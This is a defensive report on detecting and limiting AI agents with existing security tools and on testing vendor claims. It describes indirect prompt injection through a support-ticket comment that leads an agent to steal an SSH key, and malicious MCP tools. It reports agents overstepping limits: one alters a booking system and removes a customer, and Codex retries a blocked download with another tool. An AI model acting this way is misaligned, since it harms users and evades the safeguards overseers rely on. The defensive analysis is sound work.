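# Securing AI agents with existing cybersecurity products, and testing what vendors claim

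## What AI agents do and what existing security tools watch

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, repeatedly chooses actions for tools to carry out. It can open files, run commands, send email and call services on other computers, while a chatbot only returns text. Companies use agents to write code, sort support requests and process documents. The agents usually run under the account of the employee who started them.

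Those companies already own security products that watch computers, accounts and data. Vendors designed most of them to monitor the actions of people and conventional programs. How well these products can detect an agent going wrong, and whether they can stop it, depends on how agents work and what evidence each product collects. Vendors also sell newer products made for agents, but the rules for testing those are new. *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), was still a draft in June 2026. AMTSO's members include both security vendors and test laboratories.

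### The agent loop

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands). This definition covers both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines.

An engineer at OpenAI, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent:

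1. The agent program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example "list the files in this folder".
3. If the model asked for a tool call, the program executes it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user.

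The model only produces text. The program around it, often called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, like opening a file. One typed sentence can trigger many actions; Bolin mentions that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. The harness adds whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a stranger's email, to the text the model uses to choose its next step.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

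A coding agent normally runs as an ordinary program on the user's computer, so the operating system gives it the rights of whoever launched it. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Office agents can also rely on the user's rights. According to Microsoft's *Agent essentials overview*, Microsoft 365 Copilot uses the end user's access rights to determine which data it can present. With this arrangement, nobody has to create a new account or work out what access the agent will need, but an agent that makes a mistake or is hijacked can reach everything the employee can. Some agents have their own identity instead. Microsoft documents this option for agents that don't work on behalf of a particular user.

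Harnesses put checks between the model's request and its execution. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves each file edit and shell command. In its automatic mode, a second model-like filter called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions start in automatic mode by default, so a person may well not see an action before it happens.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by Anthropic in November 2024, widens what an agent can reach by providing a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers tools for a calendar or a database, say, and any agent that supports the standard can use them. Before MCP, each connection needed its own custom code. The main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement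 of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tools have also become more consequential. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which "action" tools, which change something in the world, rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

An MCP server can run remotely or on the user's own machine. The Model Context Protocol setup guide warns that a local server "runs with your user account permissions". The agent's own containment may not cover that server. Codex runs its built-in shell in a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers fall outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

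### Three ways an agent does harm

The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads, aiming to change what the agent does. The attack works because the model receives its instructions and the text it is reading in the same prompt. Harnesses label the parts of the prompt, and Bolin describes an order of priority among the labels, but the labels only influence the model and do not prevent it from following a command in a document.

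In direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent through its normal input. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes an insider who asks a software-update agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content the agent retrieves, and the user who gave the agent its task is innocent. AMTSO lists emails, tickets, calendar invitations, repository files and search results among the possible carriers. Attackers can hide the text from human readers, for instance in a comment in a web page's code, while the model still receives it.

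Malicious tools are a separate problem from prompt injection, although they can use it too. A tool's description goes into the prompt, so its author can put instructions there. An attacker can also publish a tool under a name close to a trusted one, or release a harmless tool and change its behaviour once users rely on it. A malicious local server does not need to influence the model at all, because it runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions and can read files itself. For this reason, AMTSO warns testers against treating attacks through tools as prompt injection only. Illinois Institute of Technology advises its users to treat an untrusted server as untrusted code.

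An agent can also make mistakes of its own, with no attacker involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case from Australia in which an assistant, asked to book gym classes, altered the booking system to reserve places beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo that. This behaviour is usually called specification gaming, which means that the agent achieves the stated goal in a way its user would have rejected. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a server's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots.

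The distinction matters when a company buys protection. A filter that searches incoming text for planted commands would not have helped in the gym case, because there were none. Inspecting a tool before installation does little to protect against a poisoned email. Restricting what the agent can reach reduces the damage whatever the cause.

### What EDR, SIEM, IAM and DLP look at

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records processes, files and network connections on a computer and flags programs that behave like an intruder's. It examines which program started which other program, with what command, what files the new program opened and where it connected. A classic suspicious pattern is a word processor launching a shell that downloads and runs an unknown file. When EDR finds such a pattern, it can kill the process or cut the computer off from the network. AI agents also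 start shells and open connections, and EDR records those events but not the prompt or reasoning behind them, as *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) defines a security information and event management system (SIEM) as a platform that collects, centralises and analyses log data from sources within a network or system. It helps analysts decide whether events that look harmless individually are part of an attack. For example, a login from a new country or a large download means little alone, but both on one account within ten minutes deserve an alert. A SIEM relies entirely on logs, so it cannot analyse an action that no application or device recorded. It also does not respond to attacks by itself. A companion product, which the Australian Signals Directorate calls security orchestration, automation and response, handles automated response.

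Identity and access management (IAM) systems establish who or what is acting and what it may access. They allow or refuse each login or request based on credentials such as passwords and digital tokens, a second factor such as a code on a phone, the state of the device, and the role an administrator has assigned to the account. IAM is preventive by design because it blocks refused requests before they are carried out. But its decisions are based on the account, and an agent working on delegated authority uses its user's account.

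Data loss prevention (DLP) tools look for sensitive data leaving an organisation and block it. They follow the content itself. IBM's *What is data loss prevention (DLP)?* divides this data into data in use, in motion and at rest. According to Palo Alto Networks' *What Is DLP (Data Loss Prevention)?*, the tool usually scans computers and cloud storage to find and classify sensitive data, then monitors where that data goes. It recognises sensitive data by matching patterns or verifying a checksum. For instance, the last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so the tool can ignore most random strings of the same length. Some tools also look for exact copies of the organisation's own records.

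### Detection, prevention and two kinds of error

AMTSO distinguishes detection from prevention, which product brochures often conflate. Detection means that the product identifies a harmful event and records or reports it. Prevention means that the product stops or seriously disrupts the harm, for example by blocking a tool call. A third outcome, model refusal, occurs when the model declines a harmful instruction without any action by the security product. AMTSO wants testers to report refusals but not credit the product for them.

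Products err by missing attacks and by raising false positives, that is, by flagging or blocking legitimate activity. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions in a day and 20 of them contain an attack. These counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack sessions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Legitimate sessions | 64 | 9,916 | 9,980 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

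Recall, the share of real attacks that the product catches, is 80% (16 of 20). Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 20% (16 of 80). Four in five alerts therefore waste an analyst's time, even though the product wrongly flagged only 0.64% of the legitimate sessions. Accuracy, the share of all sessions classified correctly, is 99.3% here, but it is nearly worthless as a measure because a product that never raised an alert would score 99.8%.

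Precision also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. Li and colleagues built a monitoring system for agents at Uber and tested it on 302 tasks, of which 42 were malicious. This proportion, about one in seven, is far higher than any company should expect in its daily traffic. At that rate, the invented product above would have a precision of about 95% instead of 20%, while its recall would stay at 80%.

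The worst of the other detectors that Li and colleagues tried flagged 40 of the 260 harmless tasks. At that rate, Uber's system, which processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, would produce about 1,500 false alarms daily. Real sessions differ from benchmark tasks, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but no ordinary security team could investigate that many alarms.

### A support ticket and a stolen key

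Li and colleagues describe a small case that combines most of these problems. A user asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking support and engineering requests. The agent reads the user's SSH keys, which let a computer log in to servers without a password, and makes a web request.

In a fuller, hypothetical example, an agent runs on a support engineer's laptop, with access to a shell and an MCP server for the ticket system. The engineer asks it to summarize a ticket. The model requests the ticket, the server fetches it, and the harness adds the text to the prompt. In one comment, the customer writes that diagnosing the fault requires the contents of the engineer's key folder, and gives a web address to send them to. The model requests a command that reads the private key, then a second one that posts it to that address. Both commands succeed because the engineer's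 account is allowed to read the key and the laptop is allowed to connect to the web. The engineer still receives a good summary of the ticket.

Here the attacker used indirect injection. The same file read and web request could also come from a tampered ticket server, with a request for the key "for authentication" in its tool description. They could even happen without an attack, if the ticket mentions a failed login and the model sends the key to an outside diagnostic service to check it. A log of files and connections could look nearly identical in all three cases.

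A security product's score depends on how the attack ends. If the product raises an alert about the key but the web request goes through, it has detected the theft without preventing it. If it blocks the request, it has prevented the theft, even if it missed both the customer's comment and the reading of the file. If the model ignores the comment on its own, the engineer is safe that time, but the result is not evidence that the product works.

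### The decisions a security team faces

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to handle agents within their existing security programme instead of building a separate one, while acknowledging gaps in the tools available for agents. For a security team, the work then falls into a natural order:

1. **Find the agents.** A company cannot restrict or retire software it does not know about, and a home-made script has no installer for an inventory to pick up.
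2. **Judge the current tools.** The team works out which of an agent's actions EDR, SIEM, IAM and DLP record, and which of them they can stop in time.
3. **Limit access.** An agent that cannot open the key folder cannot send the key anywhere.
4. **Consider new products** for the gaps that remain.
5. **Check the vendor's claims**, including which attacks the vendor used and whether model refusals inflated the score.
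6. **Test**, or find a test by someone independent, with legitimate work in it as well as attacks.
7. **Choose, then deploy in stages.** The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks, extending the agent's access gradually and withdrawing it again after failures.

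## Finding agents and judging their actions with endpoint and log monitoring

A company can start a list of its agents from the software inventory that many EDR products already keep for each computer. These products compile the inventory from the disk and the registry, the database where Windows stores settings. A commercial coding assistant with an installer will appear in the inventory. The inventory does not show whether anyone uses the program, and it omits agents that run without being installed.

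Canale and Soulis compared the traces that Claude Code and a home-made agent left on one Windows laptop. Claude Code left six kinds of evidence: its own program file, the shells it started, a connection to its provider, installation records, configuration folders and a history folder. The home-made agent, a short Python script that behaved in the same way, left only a connection, a shell and traces of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python scripts. Developers' machines run the interpreter all the time for other purposes.

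An inventory therefore needs several sources, each with its own gaps:

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| EDR software inventory | Agents that ship as products | Scripts, and whether anyone uses the product |
| Configuration files | MCP servers and agent settings, even when nothing is running | Servers declared in a project folder, if the search covers only the user's profile |
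| Web proxy logs | Connections to AI services on a known list | The program behind the connection, models that run on the laptop itself, and many laptops outside the office |
| EDR process and connection records | Agents at work, including scripts | Agents in virtual machines, and AI services missing from the team's list |

The configuration files are worth searching early because they name both the agent and the tools it can call. Canale and Soulis cite the security vendor Snyk, which looked at nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The inventory should also distinguish tools in use from those that have only left files behind. On the laptop of the study's first author, eight AI tools had left traces. Three were running, two were installed but idle, and three had been removed, leaving only their folders.

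### Why behaviour alone does not identify an agent

Canale and Soulis argue that a rule will fail if it relies only on the pattern in the last row of the table, where an agent holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages. This pattern looks the most promising in the table because it seems distinctive, but they argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that has nothing to do with AI.

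A Python script might contact a model provider every five seconds and pass commands to a shell. If it contacted a public index of software packages instead, it would be an ordinary automation script, but it would start the same processes and open connections at the same times.

If an agent and a harmless script behave the same way, with the same processes, connections and timing, a detector that uses only behaviour must give both the same result. It will either miss the agent or flag the script, even if the two differ in the names of their software and of the services they contact.

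This statement is trivial, as Canale and Soulis say. How much it matters in practice depends on how many programs that behave almost alike run on real machines, and a developer's machine has plenty. For example, the command `npm install`, which adds packages to a software project, downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs shells.

A detector might still be able to tell an agent from an automation script by timing, without using any names. Language models stream their answers in small pieces, and an agent tends to run a command just after an answer ends. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this possibility but tested only simpler rules, which use the process tree and whether a connection is present.

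### The test of agents and their twins

Canale and Soulis ran the test on one Windows 11 workstation, with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads. Each case ran for about half a minute, and they repeated the whole set five times.

Most of the agents sent harmless commands to a shell while contacting a real model provider with an invalid key, so every request failed and cost nothing. Others used a model server on the laptop, a relay (a server that forwards requests to a provider under another name) or an automated browser. The three components were AI software that could not act as an agent by itself, such as an MCP server with no model attached. The benign set contained three exact twins, five developer tasks such as downloading and building software, and a loop that had inherited an AI-related setting but didn't use it.

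Canale and Soulis compared four detectors. One matched the file names of known products. Two used behaviour. The narrower rule flagged any script interpreter that had a connection on the standard HTTPS port and a shell among its descendant processes, and the broader rule applied the same test to any process. Their own program, Agent Detector, also checks configuration and installation records and identifies the remote service by looking it up in a catalogue of 184 entries.

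| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| Interpreter, connection and shell | 9 | 4 | 69% | 75% |
| Any program, connection and shell | 10 | 4 | 71% | 83% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

These figures count a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. Outside the bench, the broader rule also flagged the laptop's code editor and the program that draws the Windows desktop. The rules' precision depends heavily on which cases are included. Without the three deliberate twins, the narrower rule would have had 90% precision.

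Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. It found two of the agents in only three of five runs, and in a second series with administrator rights it found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis had also used earlier runs of the same bench to correct faults, including a false alarm on the inherited setting and a failure to recognise four of the agents, so the detector had already been adjusted to those cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals for its precision and recall both run from 74% to 100% and overlap with those of the behavioural rules. Canale and Soulis rightly conclude that the bench is too small to rank detectors. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that a structural rule cannot separate twins, because that result was the same in every run.

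### Agents that a periodic scan misses

The bench scanned each agent within seconds of its start. In normal use, Agent Detector scans once an hour, and much of the evidence it looks for disappears in less time than that.

The program identifies the service behind a connection by checking the DNS cache, where a computer briefly stores the names it has translated into network addresses. Many AI services share addresses with unrelated websites, so once the name has expired, the address alone is weak evidence of which service is in use. Canale and Soulis ran agents for four such services, each holding one connection open for six minutes, and repeated the experiment three times. The program could identify OpenAI's service for less than a minute and the others for two to five minutes. Overall, 168 of 288 scans identified the service. Anthropic's service avoids this problem because Anthropic publishes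 a range of addresses reserved for it.

Agents that work in bursts are also easy to miss. One test agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Scans at random moments found it 15 times out of 40 (38%, confidence interval 23% to 54%). The program missed three other cases entirely: a script that ran for five seconds between scans, an agent whose relay was not in the catalogue, and an agent inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine on Windows.

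EDR can close part of this gap because it records continuously. Sysmon, a free logging tool from Microsoft, can record process starts, network connections and name lookups, along with the process that made them. A team could use these records to write a rule that flags any process that looks up a known AI service and then starts a shell. Canale and Soulis suggest such a rule but did not test it. It should catch the five-second script, but it would need an up-to-date list of AI services, and monitoring on the Windows side would still miss the agent in WSL 2.

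### The support ticket, event by event

Once a team knows that a program is an agent, it still has to judge what the agent does, which is harder. A hijacked agent and a healthy one are the same program talking to the same model provider, so the team can't tell them apart by the service they contact, as it could with agents and their twins.

Consider again the support engineer whose agent summarises a ticket and, on instructions hidden in a customer's comment, sends the engineer's private key to a stranger. With good logging, the two systems could hold the following:

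| Event | EDR record | What a SIEM can add |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer starts the agent | Program, user, time and parent program | The engineer's recent logins |
| The agent sends the prompt to the model | A connection to the provider | The matching entry in the proxy log |
| The MCP server fetches the ticket | The server process and its connection | The ticket system's entry that this account opened the ticket |
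| The customer's comment enters the prompt | None | None |
| The agent reads the private key | A shell and its command; in some products, the file read | A match with a rule about key files |
| The agent posts the key to the web | The process, the destination and the time | Whether any company machine has contacted that destination before |
| The engineer receives the summary | None | None |

Neither system records the arrival of the comment, the one event that makes this an attack, because it happens inside the memory of a program that is working normally.

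The file read may not appear in the logs. Computers read files constantly, and products differ in which reads they record. Sysmon, for example, can log file creation and deletion but not ordinary reads. If the agent runs a shell command to print the key, the recorded command will include the key file's path. If it uses a built-in file tool, it starts no new process, so there is no command to record. Canale and Soulis make the same point about web requests, which some agents send from their own process.

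Even if both events reach the SIEM, they look ordinary. The engineer's login program reads the same key whenever the engineer connects to a server, the account has permission to read it, and developer tools send data to the web all day.

A SIEM rule could combine the weak signals by firing when a command names a private key and, within seconds, a machine contacts a destination that no company machine has contacted before. A team should probably write that rule, since it would catch this theft if the agent used a shell. It would also fire when an engineer asks an agent to set up access to a new server, and an analyst would see nearly the same records in both alerts.

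### The records that would settle the question

To tell those alerts apart, the analyst needs the task and the text that led to each action. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records the user's prompt, the tool calls, the source of each call's arguments, and the final response. In the ticket case, such a record would show that the engineer asked only for a summary and that the upload address came from the customer's comment.

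*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) asks for more: the results of permission checks and argument validation, and how often actions went ahead without human approval. For a first version, a security team could settle for five items:

- the user's request, with the user, machine and session;
- the tools offered to the model, including their descriptions;
- each tool call, with its arguments and result;
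- any approval or refusal, and whether a person or a filter gave it;
- the time and process number, so that the entry can be matched with EDR data.

With these, an investigator can distinguish between the three possible causes of the stolen key. If the instruction to send the key is in the ticket, the attack was indirect prompt injection. If it is in the tool's description, the ticket server is suspect. If it is in neither, the model probably made the mistake on its own.

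The record's reliability depends on where it comes from. In *Agent-Sentry*, the agent itself reports the sources of its arguments, and the system does not fully trust those reports because an agent influenced by an attacker could give false ones. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by collecting evidence from outside the agent. It runs on Linux and uses eBPF, a facility for attaching small monitoring programs to the core of the operating system. It copies the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the computer encrypts and decrypts them, and records processes, files and connections at the same time.

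The program then joins the two streams by tracking which process started which, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's answer, and matching names, so that a web address in the answer can be linked to the connection that follows. A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether the actions fit the task.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a case much like the support ticket. They told an agent to download and build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read a system file and send it to a collection server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the stated goal. The monitoring slowed three developer tasks by 2.9% on average. The test shows that the two kinds of record can be joined with an acceptable slowdown.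 But it covered only one attack, with no set of legitimate sessions for comparison, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the second model would raise.

Prompts contain customer messages, source code and sometimes passwords, so a SIEM that stores them becomes a target. Canale and Soulis designed their detector never to read such content. A workable compromise is to send the list of tool calls to the SIEM and keep the full text for a short period in a separate store that few people can open. Some products obtain the text through hooks, points at which an agent lets other software inspect a step. According to pisinger's *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, Microsoft Defender can use hooks for two coding agents and has only normal endpoint telemetry for the rest.

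### What EDR and SIEM still catch

EDR can detect an attack that ends in malware without information about the agent's reasons. The best-documented case began on March 24, 2026, when attackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM, a widely used package for calling language models. The security vendor SentinelOne reports that in one customer's environment, Claude Code was running with its permission checks switched off and updated the package without human review. The infected package then launched Python with a command that decoded and ran a hidden program.

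SentinelOne's EDR had no signature for the package, but it classified the decode-and-run pattern as malicious and killed the process. It handled 424 related events in under 44 seconds. Later stages of the malware would have collected cloud credentials and installed a service that kept contacting the attackers.

This is the vendor's own account. SentinelOne writes in one place that it blocked the payload before it could run, and in another that it caught the package mid-execution. Whether the customer has to replace its passwords depends on which is true. Okta, which sells identity products, reports the hours when the infected versions were available. This corroborates the attack but does not confirm that SentinelOne blocked it.

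No one had hijacked the agent, either. It installed an update, as a developer might have done, and the malware then carried out the attack. The case is good evidence that familiar EDR methods also work against malware an agent brings in, but it is not evidence about prompt injection. In October, SentinelOne's product chief, Chris Corde, said in an interview with Alspach (2026), *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*, that conventional EDR leaves a blind spot around agent behaviour. The two positions are compatible, though SentinelOne has a commercial interest in both.

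EDR also reacts to suspicious child processes, the programs that an agent starts. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines the rules that blocked actions by Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and similar agents on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Measured by the number of machines, rules against credential theft made up 56.2% of the blocks, and rules against suspicious ways of running programs made up another 28.8%.

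In one sequence, Codex tried to download a Python installer with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that attackers also use for downloads. The installer was legitimate and came from python.org, but the EDR blocked the download at 06:47:35. Codex tried again a second later with a different output path, then made several more attempts about ten minutes after that. At 06:57:47 it switched to bitsadmin, another built-in program, and a different rule blocked that too. Sophos observes that changing tools after a block used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script, and that harmless agents now do it routinely.

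So the product worked as designed, but it stopped ordinary work. Most of the cases in the analysis are like this. For example, Claude Code decrypted browser data to automate a browser session. An old rule against disguised PowerShell commands began to fire on commands that agents had written in a similar format, so Sophos had to narrow it. Sophos would keep other rules, because reading out stored passwords is risky whoever does it.

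The analysis gives percentages without totals, and a sample as small as 73 machines could produce the main ones. It also omits the number of machines that ran agents without a block, so readers cannot calculate a false positive rate. Sophos calls the data a first pass.

The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 5.8% of them were genuine risks. At that rate, an analyst opens about 17 alerts for each genuine risk. Some of the rise may be due to more people using AI.

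Exempting agents from the noisy rules is dangerous because a hijacked agent would also be exempt. A narrower exception is safer. For example, a team might allow one browser-automation tool to decrypt browser data on developers' machines and leave the rule active for everything else the agent starts.

Known bad destinations are easier to handle. The LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to a domain whose name resembled the project's own. Reputation-based blocking does not help until someone has reported such a domain. After that, EDR or network controls can block the connection, and a SIEM search will list every machine that has already connected to the domain.

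During an incident, EDR can cut the laptop off from the network, which stops a local agent from sending anything more. It doesn't stop an agent running in a provider's cloud, and the team still has to revoke any key that has already been sent. The process record is valuable in the later investigation, even without prompts. SentinelOne's reconstruction runs from Claude Code through several shells and a package manager to the malicious Python process. In the ticket case, a similar record could show when the upload happened, where it went and, if the agent used a shell, which file was sent. The team could contain the damage with that information, but would need more to explain what caused it.

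### How thin the public evidence is

There is little public evidence on how named EDR products handle agents. SentinelOne and Sophos both describe their own products, and neither reports how many attacks got through. SentinelOne's case involved real malware and Sophos' examples were mostly harmless, so even together they do not measure recall or precision.

Demonstrations of attacks are easier to find, but they usually test the agent rather than the security product. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports one from Mozilla's 0DIN team in June 2026. While following routine steps to set up a project that looked clean, Claude Code fetched and ran a program that gave an outsider a command line on the developer's machine. EDR is designed to detect this kind of process and connection, but the demonstration does not show whether any particular product would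 have done so.

Confirmed attacks in the field are also few. In a separate review of customer cases from the year to June 2026, Sophos found 86 that its staff had tagged for AI involvement and confirmed 34 as adversarial use of AI. That category includes attackers who use AI themselves, so the number of hijacked company agents would be smaller.

In the missing case, which resembles the support ticket, an agent with legitimate access uses only permitted tools and installs nothing. A buyer can learn little about this case from a vendor's success against malware, and conventional laboratory tests of EDR were not built around it either. For now, a company has to test the case itself to find out what its own tools would record.

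### Checking coverage with harmless actions

Canale and Soulis's bench is a good model for such a trial because it used invalid keys, harmless commands, a twin for comparison and repeated runs. A security team needs a test machine with the company's normal EDR settings, a test account, a decoy key that opens nothing, and its own web server to receive the uploads. The team should agree the test with whoever runs the monitoring, so that nobody starts a real emergency response.

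| Action for the agent | Record to look for |
|---|---|
| List the files in a folder | The agent as parent of the new process |
| Print the decoy key with a shell command | The command, with the path of the key |
| Read the decoy key with the built-in file tool | Any record of the read |
| Send the decoy key to the company's test server | The process, the destination, and an alert if a rule exists |
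| Call a harmless tool on a test MCP server | The server's process or connection, and the tool call itself |
| Download an installer from python.org with certutil | A block or an alert |
| Download the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus vendors treat as malware by agreement | A block, with the agent in the process history |
| Visit a test address on the company's own blocklist | A refused connection |

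The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Carry out each action through every agent the company uses, then repeat it by hand and from a plain script. If the records look the same, the monitoring cannot tell who acted.
2. Start the test programs independently of any other agent. A coding agent ran the bench for Canale and Soulis, and at first their detector attributed a test server to that agent.
3. Repeat each action at least five times at irregular intervals. In the study, regular scans kept landing at nearly the same point in the cycle of a regular agent, which distorted the result. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of only 48%.
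4. For every attempt, note whether the event reached the EDR console, whether it reached the SIEM, how long that took, and whether the product raised an alert or blocked the action.
5. If the model refuses an action, log the refusal separately and run the same command from a script. Otherwise the model's caution will hide a gap in the monitoring.
6. Repeat the main actions inside WSL 2 or any other virtual machine that developers use.
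7. Isolate the machine from the EDR console while the agent is working, and check that it can no longer reach the test server.
8. Give the records to an analyst who does not know which actions came from an agent, and ask which of them deserve investigation.

Each gap then needs an explanation, and the first guess may be wrong. Canale and Soulis first blamed missing administrator rights when their program failed to identify several services. The program failed the same way with those rights, and the cause turned out to be an error in how it looked up names. In a company, an event missing from the SIEM may still be on the laptop, in which case the fault is in forwarding and is easy to fix.

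In a hypothetical test, EDR records the read of a decoy key in all five attempts with a shell command but in none with the agent's built-in file tool. The upload appears in the log every time but triggers no alert. The team can add a SIEM rule to alert on the upload, but no rule can catch the file tool's read because EDR recorded no event for it to match. To address that gap, the team can try to obtain the agent's tool-call records or make sure the agent can't access the real key. The tests are worth repeating after each major update to the agent or the EDR product, since either can change what gets logged.

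## Limiting agents with identity, access and data controls

A company that cannot record every file an agent reads can still block the agent from reading its most sensitive files. These limits work even if no one notices an attack. Most companies can set them with the identity systems, network filters and DLP they already run.

Identity systems perform two separate checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that party may do what it asks. Using an agent also involves delegation, in which one party lets another act with some of its authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that people often delegate to agents without defining any limits. For example, someone who types "triage these tickets" states a goal and leaves the model to work out which actions the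 goal requires.

Many online services delegate access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without learning the password. The program receives an access token, a string that it attaches to each request. The token's scopes, such as `files.read`, define what its holder may do. The service checks the token and its scopes before carrying out the request.

### The confused deputy

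In the support-ticket example, the customer's comment leads to a theft that passes every check because the agent acts with the engineer's login and permissions. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with legitimate access into using that access on their behalf.

Surapani and colleagues describe a longer example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards that request to a finance agent but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The finance agent holds a valid token, so the payment service accepts the request and pays. The token identifies the caller, but the service has no record that the request came from a stranger's email.

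*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem more narrowly, as an agent using its own rights to access something its user is not allowed to access. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and an agent with administrative access to the personnel database returns them. A company can prevent this by checking the employee's rights instead of the agent's. This check would not help in the ticket case, because the engineer is allowed to read the key.

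Many agents don't check the details of an action. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three kits for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether a particular call is acceptable with the values the model supplied. In a demonstration with a mock shop, LangChain executed a tool call that changed the account receiving the shop's money to an attacker's account, because it checked only that the account number had the right format. Developers can add their own check.

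### Whose account the agent uses

The damage a tricked agent can do depends first on the account behind it. Companies use three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the log shows | What the company can revoke | How far damage can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows the user's session | The engineer, whoever acted | The engineer's session, which also interrupts the engineer | Everything the engineer can reach |
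| Several agents share a service account, an account meant for software | The account, but not which agent or person was behind it | The shared credential, which stops every agent using it | Everything any of those agents needs, for all their users |
| The agent has its own identity and acts on the user's behalf | The agent and the engineer, if the token names both and the service records both | That agent's access alone | At best, only what the engineer may do and the company has also granted to the agent |

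Most coding agents use the user's session. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft Defender. The ChatGPT desktop program on one laptop has no cloud permissions of its own, but it can reach stored files, servers and an encryption key through the user's Amazon account.

Shared service accounts often rely on an API key, a fixed password for programs. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A shared account also makes the salary case possible, since it may have rights that the person asking lacks.

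NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system operating it. This limits damage only if the agent's permissions are narrow. An agent that has its own identity but all the rights of the engineer who operates it is easier to trace, but it can do just as much damage.

### Separate identities

Microsoft and Okta both sell identity features for agents. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, an agent identity has no credentials of its own. Microsoft says a blueprint, the template used to create agents, obtains tokens for the identity once a user or administrator has consented. Each identity can have a human sponsor, and a Microsoft workflow transfers sponsorship when that person leaves so that no agent is left without an owner.

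Okta's Agent SSO, which became generally available on August 24, 2026, uses an OAuth extension called Cross App Access. Okta says an administrator defines which agent may connect to which application, and the agent then exchanges proof of the user's login for an access token. The application must also support Cross App Access. According to WorkOS, another identity vendor, Okta arranges the connection, but the application must validate the grant and issue the token itself. Okta lists Atlassian, which makes the Jira ticket system, among the companies that support the standard.

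Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of rules for granting access, can block agents that it rates as high-risk, but administrators can easily misread what its rules cover. When an agent acts on behalf of a user, the token's subject is the user. Entradiff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports a clarification that rules aimed at agent identities don't apply to this traffic. A company that wrote only such a rule would miss what Microsoft calls the most common access pattern, for which Microsoft offers a separate template.

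In the ticket example, a separate identity lets the ticket system record that the agent read the ticket for the engineer, and lets the company revoke the agent's access without affecting the engineer's. It does not protect the key, because the agent still reads local files under the engineer's account, so the company has to separate the two on the laptop as well. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, which gives programs access only to selected files. The theft fails if the company runs both the agent and the MCP server inside the container and leaves the key folder out of it.

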